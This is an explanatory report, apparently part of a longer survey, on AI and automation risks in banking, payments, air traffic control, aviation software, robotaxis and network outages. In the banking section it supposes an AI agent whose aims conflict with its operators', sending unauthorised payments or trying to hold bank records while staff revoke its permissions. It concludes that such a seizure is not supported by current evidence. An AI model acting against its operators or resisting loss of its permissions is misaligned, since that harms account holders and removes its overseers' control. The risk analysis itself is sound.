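Collusion would make markets less fair and prices less informative, but it would not necessarily cause a crash. A more direct danger is that a trading model rewarded only for profit might learn to profit by amplifying a shock that started elsewhere. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, raised this possibility in a 2024 speech, according to a summary by Regulation Tomorrow (2024).

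### What the official assessments conclude

The Bank of England has become more concerned about AI, but not about a crisis already under way. In October 2025, Hall told MPs that the Bank at the time saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened. Breeden rejected the accusation in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026).

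By November 2026, the Bank was writing that recent incidents showed how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and in groups. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Policy Committee still considers agents to be in limited use in systemically important functions, but wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority.

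The Bank is also testing the danger in Project Logos, a joint study with the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements in which AI agents act as portfolio managers in simulated markets. The Bank is examining whether circuit breakers or emergency stops would help if agents did herd, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reports that Breeden considers it unrealistic to have a person approve everything an agent does.

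The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, found in October 2025 that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance and lacked comparable data. It has since drawn up 12 practices for responsible AI adoption, covering matters such as testing and incident management.

The International Monetary Fund reported in its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 that AI-driven investment funds replaced their holdings about once a month, whereas most actively managed funds took more than a year. Some AI-driven funds traded even more during the turmoil of March 2020. But these funds were small, and the IMF also thought that AI could improve risk management and make markets more liquid. The case for AI-driven crashes therefore rests mostly on simulation and reasoning so far. The mechanism is credible because simpler programs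 have already produced it, but nobody has reliably estimated its probability.

### When an agent pays

An AI agent that shops for someone needs a way to pay that doesn't give it unlimited use of their card. Card networks and technology companies have developed similar systems in which the customer approves a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the agent may buy, such as running shoes for under £100 by Friday. The card network can then issue a token, a substitute card number that works only for that agent and within set limits. When the agent pays, the customer's bank checks the token and scores the purchase for fraud risk as usual.

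Google's payment protocol for AI agents, announced in 2025, lets customers sign off the exact basket and price if they are present for the purchase. If they are not, the agent can buy on its own within limits they signed earlier. In both cases, fixed rules can enforce the spending limit however badly the model misreads the request, but they cannot stop the agent from buying the wrong item within that limit.

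British law protects customers against payments they did not authorise, but it was not written for cases where an AI agent has permission to pay and makes a mistake.

| What goes wrong | Who would probably bear the loss in Britain | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys the wrong item within its limits | The customer, unless the shop takes it back, as it must within 14 days for most online purchases | Whether the agent's supplier owes compensation |
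| The agent spends more than the customer allowed | The bank, if the payment counts as unauthorised | Whether giving the agent access amounted to consent |
| A fraudster tricks the agent into making a bank transfer | The two banks, up to £85,000, if the rules on fraud refunds apply | Whether deceiving an agent counts as deceiving its owner |
| A thief steals the agent's token | The bank, unless the customer was grossly negligent | What counts as negligence with an agent |

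The Financial Policy Committee has also said that liability and compensation for such payments are unresolved, according to Business Quarter. Banks first have to establish which system made a payment, for whom and with what authority, and some have restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts. In November the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) added expectations for the companies that build and offer these products, including technology providers and social media platforms.

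### Could AI seize the banks?

A wrongly frozen account is a common problem that can look like a seizure to the customer. A model may flag an unusual pattern, after which the bank blocks the account and the customer cannot find anyone to explain why. In Britain, a bank that suspects money laundering may have to wait up to seven working days for the National Crime Agency's consent before releasing money, and telling the customer about the suspicion can be a crime. The bank's staff still control the account, but the customer may be unable to pay rent while it is frozen.

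People also fear that payments will stop. On 1 June 2018, a network switch in one of Visa's European data centres partly failed, and the backup did not take over properly. About 5.2 million card payments failed across Europe over ten hours. Nine large British banks and building societies told the Treasury Committee that they had at least 803 hours of unplanned outages between January 2023 and February 2025. They mostly gave ordinary causes, such as faulty software changes and problems at suppliers.

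Stealing money is easier than taking over a bank, because thieves need access only until the payment goes through. In February 2016, criminals who had hacked Bangladesh's central bank used its credentials to request nearly $1 billion from its account in New York. They stole $81 million, and other banks stopped most of the rest, partly through luck. An AI agent with similar permissions could send such requests, either because it malfunctioned or because its aims conflicted with its operators'.

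To seize the banks, an AI system would have to keep control of records at many institutions while staff revoked its permissions, disconnected servers and restored backups. Other banks could refuse its payments, and the central bank could refuse to settle them. Suppliers shared by many banks would make widespread disruption easier, but running a banking system while everyone else in it resisted would be much harder than disrupting payments. Current evidence supports fears of theft, outages and market crashes too fast for supervisors to respond to, but not fears of a lasting seizure. That conclusion would be less secure if banks let AI agents both change core records and manage the accounts of the staff responsible for stopping them.

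## Transport

Transport engineers try to make vehicles stop when something fails, because a collision, unlike a mistaken bank payment, cannot be reversed. Stopping works well on railways, less well on city streets, and not at all for an aircraft in flight.

### SMART and the ground stop of 13 November 2026

On 10 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced that it was expanding an AI planning tool to all 22 of its en route centres, which direct high-altitude flights. Three days later, the agency halted departures across the country for more than four hours. It was the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001, and reporters asked that evening whether the tool was responsible.

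The FAA's SMART tool (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict where traffic will exceed capacity. According to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026), FAA specialists in Washington review the data and send scheduling recommendations to the agency's command centre in Virginia. The command centre passes them to the facilities that manage the affected airspace, where local managers decide whether to act on them.

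If SMART predicts that a storm will push 60 flights an hour into airspace that can take 45, for example, it might recommend a longer route for some of them. If the prediction is wrong, those flights waste fuel, or controllers have an unexpectedly busy hour. SMART cannot turn an aircraft, and controllers are still responsible for keeping aircraft apart. People review its recommendations at several points, although automation bias could make those reviews less thorough than they are supposed to be.

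There were good reasons to question how quickly the FAA expanded SMART. On 9 October, more than two dozen lawmakers asked it to suspend the tool's first trial, around Washington, until it answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reported that they also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation. The FAA announced the expansion only 50 days after the trial began on 21 September. It said SMART had saved an average of 10 minutes on each flight it helped to reroute, but there had been only 180 of these flights, fewer than four a day, which is too few to reveal rare problems.

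The failure on 13 November was in the telecommunications network that carries radar data and radio calls. At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, the network became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres, according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). Controllers did not lose radar or radio completely, but they could no longer rely on either. More than 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the ground stop began at around 3:54 p.m. Those aircraft still had to land, so the FAA kept others on the ground, except for medical flights, critical cargo and law enforcement.

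The FAA measured roughly 200 to 250 connection attempts a second. A modern data centre can handle far more, but the FAA's network included ageing equipment. The network stabilised after L3Harris, the contractor that runs it, blocked connections from a radar installation in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas. Departures resumed at 8:15 p.m., but disruption lasted for days. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports that the disruption affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers.

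### Who was to blame

L3Harris had been installing a new network device in El Dorado as part of a move from copper wire to optical fibre. On 30 November, the company said that two types of router were incompatible, that the recent switch to fibre had made the problem worse, and that the resulting "flooding" of messages had overwhelmed the network.

Messages can multiply in this way when a network contains a loop. Devices normally pass a message along until it reaches its destination, but in a loop they may keep copying it and sending it back to one another. If each device forwards two copies, one message becomes 1,024 after ten steps. The real network may not have followed this exact pattern, but Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy described a loop of data to senators.

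The companies and officials involved disagree about why the flood began.

| Who | What they blame |
|---|---|
| L3Harris | Incompatible routers, with the problem made worse by the switch to fibre |
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the device's maker, Juniper | The settings, because the device worked as L3Harris had configured it |
| Bryan Bedford, head of the FAA | A bad installation on a flawed fibre line |
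| Sean Duffy, Transportation Secretary | L3Harris's configuration and inadequate monitoring, along with weak FAA oversight |

The companies also disagree about what the device was. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's chief executive, Antonio Neri, said it was a "circuit to packet" platform, which lets older equipment communicate over a newer network, and not a router. Ryan (2026) reported in *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage* that Neri also said a multicasting feature, which sends one message to many recipients, had been switched on unnecessarily. L3Harris said it had asked the router manufacturer for a software change, while Hewlett Packard Enterprise said it had received no such request. L3Harris had not named the manufacturer it asked, so both statements could be true.

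Bedford gave the most detailed official account in testimony to a House subcommittee on 1 December. According to Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026), he said technicians had tried and failed to install the device on 21 October. On 13 November, the fibre line was still causing trouble, but the technician "forced it through", which set off the flood over a backup copper line. The technician was experienced, and workers had installed the same kind of device at least 68 times without problems.

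Duffy told a Senate subcommittee the next day that the equipment was not defective and called the outage "our vendor's error". He also admitted that the FAA had not supervised its contractor closely enough. His department then asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris, which welcomed the investigation. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that Duffy and L3Harris disagreed about whether the company had handed over its network logs.

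The FAA has not published a final finding. On the eve of the hearings, it still publicly described the root cause as under investigation, and Duffy called the department's own inquiry preliminary in his memo to the inspector general. Each account also serves the interests of whoever gave it. The companies could face large claims, and Duffy was asking Congress for another $50.1 billion to modernise air traffic control, which is easier to justify if old equipment gets much of the blame.

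### Why suspicion fell on AI

None of these accounts involves SMART. On the evening of the outage, Duffy said that SMART had no connection to STARS or ERAM, the main computer systems that controllers use to track aircraft, and could not possibly have affected them. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) also reported that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said nothing found so far pointed to a cyberattack or to interference by AI. Duffy had helped to launch SMART, so he had a reason to defend it, and a few hours is a short time to rule anything out.

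How the outage ended is better evidence. The flood came from two identified sites, and the network recovered when L3Harris cut them off. SMART was still available to planners, and nobody has reported having to switch it off to restore service.

People suspected AI mainly because of the timing, but the FAA's network changes so often that almost any outage will come soon after something new. A reporter who had known about the work in El Dorado could have made a much better guess at the cause. A similar outage in 2009, which did not involve AI, delayed 820 flights. The inspector general traced it to a router misconfigured by a technician from Harris, which later became part of L3Harris.

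Blaming AI too early can distract people from the controls that would have helped in this case, such as testing a device before connecting it to the live network, abandoning an installation that keeps failing, and automatically isolating a site that sends too many messages. The FAA still has to answer lawmakers' questions about SMART's testing and training, whatever caused the ground stop.

The outage supports the more general fear of automation failing faster than people can fix it. Managers stopped departures within about half an hour because they had a procedure for that. Finding the source of the flood took much longer, and Duffy criticised L3Harris for the delay.

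### MCAS, the program that overpowered pilots

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner are much stronger evidence for the fear that people cannot overrule a machine. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS followed fixed rules and could not learn.

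Boeing had fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s. At a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, the engines made the nose rise more easily. Boeing added MCAS to compensate. If the measured angle was too high while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down.

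The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On the Lion Air jet, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS responded to a danger that did not exist. Indonesian investigators concluded that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated the sensor. Comparing the two sensors' readings would have revealed the error, but not which sensor was right.

MCAS could also activate repeatedly. It moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees a second, so a full command took about nine seconds. Pilots could stop and reverse the movement with a switch on the control column, but if the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS started again. If a pilot reversed only 1.5 degrees of each 2.5-degree command, the stabiliser would be 3 degrees further nose-down after three activations.

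The Lion Air captain countered more than 20 of these commands. He then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea about 12 minutes after take-off. The report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) listed nine contributing factors, including the design of MCAS, the miscalibrated sensor, and gaps in maintenance and crew communication.

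The crew had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. An early safety assessment put the limit for each MCAS command at 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees during development, and some FAA officials did not learn of the change. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupted automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser. Boeing disabled that safeguard while MCAS was active because it would have stopped MCAS from working.

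Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement, since it was a known emergency with a standard procedure. A US House committee reported in 2020 that federal guidance allowed pilots four seconds to respond. In that time, MCAS could move the stabiliser by about 1.1 degrees, at 0.27 degrees per second. But in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, long enough for MCAS to complete a full command, and had judged the result catastrophic.

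The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had simulated an unwanted MCAS command but not the other effects of a faulty sensor. In the accidents, the faulty reading also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots could act in a second but took far longer to understand the problem.

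Pilots could stop MCAS by switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. When the same fault appeared on the Lion Air jet's previous flight, the crew did this with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and they landed safely. The Ethiopian pilots also switched off the motor, following guidance Boeing had issued after the first crash. But by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. They apparently restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and they could not recover.

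The Ethiopian investigators' 2022 report concentrated on MCAS. The US board agreed that MCAS was a central cause but thought the report gave too little attention to the crew's performance, including their failure to reduce engine thrust from its take-off setting. Better flying might have saved the aircraft, but a safety system should not depend on exceptional pilots when one sensor fails.

Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and switches itself off if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the column. These changes limited the program's authority without making it more intelligent, and such limits would be just as useful for an AI model that controls equipment.

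### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and driverless taxis operated by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped in the road with their hazard lights flashing. Some blocked junctions. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

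Waymo had designed its cars to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, as California law requires of human drivers. The company explained a few days later that a car would sometimes also request confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to go. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars requested confirmation at the same time that the requests piled up, and some cars waited in traffic for an answer.

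Remote workers at Waymo answer questions and suggest routes, but they do not normally drive the cars. In early 2026, Waymo told a US senator that about 70 of them were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That ratio may be enough on an ordinary day, but the usual formula for supervising many machines fails when a power cut makes them all need help at the same time.

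Suppose 20 workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If cars send 60 requests a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After ten minutes, 200 requests are waiting, and a new one takes five minutes to reach a worker. Meanwhile, the stationary cars hold up others, some of which may then ask for help too.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out, and by revising its emergency procedures. The software change reduced human oversight, because the company had found that the cars' frequent requests for human input were a cause of the trouble. This is reasonable if the cars handle dark signals well, but it leaves fewer chances for a person to catch a mistake.

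California's regulators looked into the stoppages, although some of the most relevant rules were already in progress. A state law passed in 2024 and in effect since July 2026 requires robotaxi companies to direct their fleets to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an emergency message from officials. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles also adopted rules in 2026 that require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. These rules should help firefighters to clear a street, but a car that is stuck because its software cannot select a route across a junction may also be unable to leave the area.

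A similar stoppage happened in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026, without a power cut. About 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the roads, some with passengers inside, and police attributed the stoppage to a system malfunction. A fault in shared software or a shared network can stop a whole fleet, whereas a human driver's illness or mistake usually affects one car.

### Are robotaxis safer than human drivers?

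Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In a 2025 study in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo researchers compared the cars' crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same cities. Crashes with a suspected serious or fatal injury were 85% less frequent, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 99%. In Waymo's own count to the end of 2025, which covered more than 170 million miles, the reduction was about 90%.

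The interval is wide because serious crashes are rare. Deaths are even rarer, at about 1.2 per 100 million vehicle miles in the United States, so average drivers would have been involved in about two deaths over the distance Waymo had covered. A company whose cars were equally safe could have none or four by chance. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers.

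Another limit is that Waymo did the analysis itself, though outsiders can check much of it because companies must report crashes to the federal government. Its cars have mostly driven in cities with mild weather, and the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety features. The results also apply only to Waymo, and other companies' cars may be better or worse.

Crash rates also leave out dangerous mistakes that do not cause a crash. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times, and Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 to fix the problem. The stoppages in San Francisco also barely affect crash rates, because blocking an ambulance does not count as a crash. Robotaxis could prevent many injuries in an ordinary year and still block roads during an earthquake.

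### Railways, where stopping is safe

Railway interlockings override people's decisions every day, which makes passengers safer. When a signaller requests a route for a train, the interlocking checks that the track is clear, that the points (the movable rails at a junction) are locked in the right position, and that no conflicting route is in use. The signal stays red unless sensors confirm all three conditions.

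MCAS also overrode people, but it did so by acting on a single sensor reading, in an aircraft that could not stop. A railway interlocking only withholds permission for a train to proceed. If a railway used AI to plan its timetable and the AI requested a dangerous route, the interlocking would block it, just as it would block the same request from a tired signaller. A bad plan could still cause hours of delays.

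| System | What had control | What happens if it stops acting |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | People, with advice from AI | Planners use their earlier methods |
| MCAS | Fixed-rule software, against the pilots | The pilots fly without it |
| Robotaxi | A trained model, sometimes with remote advice | The car stops, possibly in the way |
| Interlocking | Fixed-rule logic that can refuse a signaller | Signals turn red and trains wait |

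Fail-safe design depends on proper maintenance. Near Clapham Junction in London in 1988, a technician left an old wire loose during rewiring. It touched a terminal and fed current that kept a signal from turning red, and 35 people died in the resulting collision. Newer systems can fail in less visible ways. On the Cambrian line in Wales in 2017, a computer restarted and stopped sending temporary speed limits to trains, while the signallers' display still showed the limits as active. Several trains exceeded the limits before a driver reported the problem, but nobody was hurt.

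Stopping a train can also create dangers if it stands still for too long. In March 2018, passengers stuck for hours in the cold near Lewisham in London climbed down onto the tracks, where the electric rail could have killed them. Railways therefore need a way to get trains moving again as well as to stop them.

### Which transport fears have grounds

The fear that automation will overpower its operators has the strongest grounds, because this has already happened in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. The flight-control software involved was not AI, but a trained model with the same authority and a single sensor could cause the same kind of accident. For people who fear being unable to step in, the important questions are therefore how much a system can do before a person can respond and whether that person knows the system exists.

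Robotaxis in the same fleet have also stopped at the same time and blocked streets. The known harm so far has mostly been delay, but a similar stoppage during a large fire could lead to deaths. The common fear that these cars crash more than human drivers do has less support, at least for Waymo.

A nationwide halt to flights is also a realistic fear, though the one in November 2026 apparently began with a badly handled network upgrade. Nothing in these cases suggests that AI is about to seize aircraft or trains. SMART can only make recommendations, and railway signalling doesn't carry out unsafe commands from a planning program. These safeguards would weaken if the FAA began to apply SMART's recommendations automatically, or if a railway let an AI system bypass its interlocking to save time.

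## Communications networks and cloud services

A railway can fail safely by stopping its trains, but a communications network has no comparable safe state. If a phone network stops working, someone may be unable to call an ambulance. Networks can also be slow to repair, because engineers often use the same network to reach the failed equipment.

### How a message finds its way

Computers on the internet find one another by number. When someone types a web address, their device looks up the matching number in the Domain Name System (DNS), a directory spread across many servers. Each company publishes the entries for its own names. Other computers keep a copy of each answer for a set time, often between a minute and a day, so a correction can take a while to reach everyone.

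The number identifies the destination but not the route to it. The internet joins more than 70,000 separately run networks and has no central map, so each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. The neighbours add themselves to the path and pass the announcement on, until every network has a list of possible routes. If a network withdraws its announcement, the others delete the route and can no longer deliver messages to those addresses.

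BGP relies heavily on trust. In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan by announcing a false route to its addresses. The announcement leaked abroad, and much of the world lost access to YouTube for about two hours. Many networks now check announcements against signed records of who holds which addresses, but some still don't.

Engineers once typed most DNS entries and routes by hand. Large cloud companies, which rent out computing and storage over the internet, change them too often for that, so their software updates them automatically, following fixed rules.

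### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how such software failed in northern Virginia on the night of 19 October 2025. AWS (Amazon Web Services) is the largest cloud company, and DynamoDB is a database that many of its customers and its own services depend on. One program, the Planner, checks which DynamoDB servers are healthy and regularly writes a new plan for the DNS entries. AWS runs three copies of a second program, the Enactor, to publish the plans, so that if one breaks the others can continue.

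That night two Enactors collided. The plan numbers here are invented, but the steps are from AWS's account.

1. The first Enactor picks up plan 100, checks that it is newer than the plan in force, and starts to publish it. Unusual delays hold it up.
2. The Planner writes many more plans. The second Enactor picks up plan 140 and quickly publishes it everywhere.
3. The second Enactor starts a clean-up that deletes very old plans.
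4. The first Enactor finally reaches DynamoDB's main entry and replaces plan 140 with plan 100. It does not repeat the age check from step 1.
5. The clean-up deletes plan 100, which is now in use, and leaves the entry empty.

Engineers call this a race condition because the result depends on which program acts first. The loss of the active plan prevented every Enactor from applying a later one, so the software could not repair the damage and staff had to restore the entry by hand.

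| Time since the failure | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 minutes | Engineers identified DNS as the source |
| 1 hour 27 minutes | Temporary fixes brought back important internal tools |
| 2 hours 37 minutes | Engineers restored the DNS entries |
| 5 hours 40 minutes | Customers could start new virtual servers again, within limits |
| 9 hours 48 minutes | Engineers switched off an automatic function that was removing healthy equipment |
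| 14 hours 32 minutes | The main disruption ended |

The repair was quick compared with the recovery. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the software that manages AWS's physical servers had gradually lost contact with them. When the database came back, the software tried to reconnect to all of them at once. The attempts took so long that they timed out before finishing, which created more work. AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this, so engineers tried several remedies before limiting incoming requests and restarting some of the machines.

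Because of a backlog of network settings, some new servers then went into service before their settings arrived and failed automatic health checks. The checks kept removing working equipment and putting it back until engineers turned off the automatic response. People could diagnose the outage and override the software, but they could not have prevented the collision or cleared the backlog quickly.

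The outage affected much more than databases. According to heise online's *AWS Outage*, the messaging service Signal was down for hours. People phoning companies that use AWS's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence. AWS customers could not open support cases for nearly three hours because a faulty account check blocked them from the support site.

AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also decided to limit how much equipment the health checks can remove at once, which is a form of circuit breaker.

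### Facebook locks out its own engineers

During the outage of 4 October 2021, engineers at Facebook knew they needed to step in but could not reach their machines. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that, during routine maintenance, a command meant to assess the capacity of its backbone, the private network between its data centres, had disconnected the whole backbone. A checking tool should have blocked the command, but the tool had a bug. Facebook would not give Communications of the ACM any further details, so outsiders cannot judge how easily better testing would have found the bug.

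Facebook's DNS servers were at smaller sites around the world. If one of them lost contact with the data centres, it withdrew its BGP announcement so that users would go to a healthy site. This rule is sensible when one site has a problem, but on that day every site lost contact at the same time. They all withdrew their announcements, and the DNS servers "became unreachable even though they were still operational". Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* recounts that, from outside, it looked as if someone had pulled the cables from Facebook's data centres all at once. WhatsApp and Instagram also disappeared.

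The engineers' usual remote access depended on the failed network, and their separate emergency connection was down too. Many of their diagnostic tools needed DNS. Facebook sent people to the data centres, but it had designed the buildings to keep intruders out and the equipment to resist tampering even by someone with physical access, so authorised staff took longer to get in and start work.

After reconnecting the backbone, Facebook staff could not turn everything on at once. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Facebook had rehearsed losing an entire data centre or region, though never the whole backbone, and those drills helped staff restore the load gradually. Richard (2022) said in a later talk, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, that the outage lasted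 about six hours.

Facebook considered slower recovery from a rare accident a reasonable tradeoff for better everyday security. That may be right for a social network, but an emergency phone service could hardly accept a six-hour outage. Although no AI was involved, the case comes closer than most to the public fear that nobody will be able to step in. An emergency connection is useful only if it keeps working when everything else has failed, and staff can test this beforehand by disconnecting the main network in a drill.

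Both companies had relied on automatic health checks designed for cases where most of the network was working. The checks protect users by removing a faulty machine, but if a shared fault makes every machine fail the check, they remove all the machines and the service goes down.

### When emergency calls fail

On 18 September 2025, three-quarters of the people who called Australia's emergency number, Triple Zero, through part of Optus's mobile network could not get through. The failure lasted about 14 hours. Optus's board commissioned an independent review by Kerry Schott, and TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, reprinted detailed coverage of the review's findings.

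The cause was a planned firewall upgrade. Earlier upgrades like it had not required engineers to isolate the equipment, but an Optus engineer decided to do so "to err on the side of caution". Isolating it was safe only if someone diverted the traffic first. Optus's instructions to its contractor, Nokia, did not make this clear, and Nokia chose a 2022 procedure that omitted the diversion. Three reviewers failed to notice. Shortly after midnight, Nokia locked the gateway. Ordinary calls soon moved to other gateways, but emergency calls did not.

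Of 605 attempted emergency calls, 84 connected by another path within Optus, 66 connected through a different operator, and 455 never connected. The Nightly (2026) reports that police linked two deaths to the failed calls, while some earlier news reports gave three or four.

A phone that cannot make an emergency call through its own operator is supposed to switch to any other network in range, a fallback called camp-on. But Optus's masts were still transmitting, so each phone had to establish that the call was failing before it looked elsewhere. Optus had also cut the time a phone spends actively trying to connect from 600 seconds to 10, because some older Google phones had been unable to retry after a failed call. According to the review, this safety fix may have made camp-on less likely to work. Some phones also searched for a 3G network, which Australian operators had already shut down.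 Calls that succeeded often took 40 to 60 seconds to connect.

Optus restored the service within minutes of telling Nokia to unlock the gateway, but it had taken almost all of the 14 hours to notice the problem. Two alerts appeared within about half an hour of the work starting, but Nokia took the first for a side effect of the upgrade and nobody investigated the second. Checks after the work showed more calls failing, and staff missed that too. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, so failures in individual states did not stand out. Five customers reported the fault, but the call-centre script gave staff no way to escalate the reports. Optus tested the line after the ambulance service in South Australia contacted the company at 1:31 p.m.

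Its competitor Telstra, which answers Triple Zero calls for the whole country, saw nothing unusual either. It told a parliamentary inquiry that 66 extra calls from other networks over 14 hours did not stand out, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*.

Schott counted at least ten mistakes and attributed them to carelessness and poor discipline. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) objects that the engineer who locked the gateway followed the approved procedure exactly, and that the review never established why Nokia had chosen that procedure. This criticism is persuasive, because telling staff to be more careful would not have helped the three reviewers see a missing step. A form that prevented anyone from locking a gateway before its traffic had moved might have meant they didn't need to catch the error.

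In July 2026, Australia's communications regulator, ACMA, took Optus to court for allegedly breaching its emergency-call duties on 1,005 occasions (ACMA, 2026). Each breach carries a penalty of up to A$250,000, so the theoretical maximum is about A$251 million. ACMA's *Action on telco consumer protections* (2026) records two other investigations that the regulator opened early in the year, one into a fault at Telstra.

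Telstra later had a larger outage. The Nationals, an opposition party, said in a press release that 604 Triple Zero calls had encountered an error and that payment terminals had been disrupted at up to 80,000 businesses. The party used these figures to criticise the government, but attributed them to evidence given to senators.

### Networks that run themselves

People made and approved every important decision in the Optus failure. A program that placed a test call in each state every few minutes, and reversed the latest change if a call failed, could have ended it before most people woke up. Phone companies make a similar argument for automating more of their work. TM Forum, an industry association of operators and their suppliers, grades how automated networks are on a scale from 0 to 5.

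| Level | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Provides monitoring tools | Run the network by hand |
| 1 | Carries out repetitive tasks that engineers have set up | Analyse and decide |
| 2 | Controls some equipment by itself under set conditions | Handle everything else |
| 3 | Adjusts parts of the network as conditions change | Set aims and deal with harder cases |
| 4 | Predicts problems and makes decisions across several parts of the network | Set aims and supervise |
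| 5 | Runs all services in all conditions | Set no more than the overall purpose |

Most operators have rated themselves at around level 2 or 3 in TM Forum's surveys. China Mobile, the world's largest mobile operator by customers, set itself a target of level 4 by 2025. A rating may not describe an operator's whole network, because an operator can reach level 4 for one task, such as diagnosing faults on fibre lines, while its staff still handle others by hand. TM Forum's certificates often cover a single task.

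The changes software most often makes without approval are small and reversible. At night, for example, it can switch off some of a mast's frequency bands to save electricity and switch them back on when demand rises. It also moves phones from crowded masts to quieter ones and adjusts the angle of antennas. Software has done much of this using fixed rules since the early days of 4G, and operators increasingly use trained models to predict demand. A wrong prediction usually slows data for a few minutes.

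Operators are also starting to use AI agents. In early 2025, Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud announced that they were developing one to detect and correct problems in Telekom's mobile network. An announcement like this is weak evidence of how much an agent does alone, but it shows that the industry wants AI to act on networks as well as advise the people who run them.

Collisions like the one at AWS also become more likely as more programs act independently. One program might switch off a mast to save power while another shifts traffic onto it to relieve a neighbouring mast. Engineers can give one program priority or make both obtain a lock before they change the same equipment. Foreseeing every conflict is harder when the programs are trained models from several suppliers. For emergency calls, the most important safeguard is probably to limit what the software can change, since a model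 that saves electricity doesn't need permission to reroute Triple Zero calls.

### The outages of November 2026

Four large organisations had technical failures between 12 and 17 November 2026, around the same time as the nationwide halt to US flights. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, found that people on social media responded with annoyance, jokes and conspiracy theories.

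| Organisation | Date | Published cause | Evidence about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | 12–13 November | A defect in a July update | Microsoft said AI and agents did not cause it |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | A software bug that affected internal hardware | None published |
| Apple | 17 November | An internal update | None published |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | From 17 November | Maintenance, which an official linked to security patches | Indirect |

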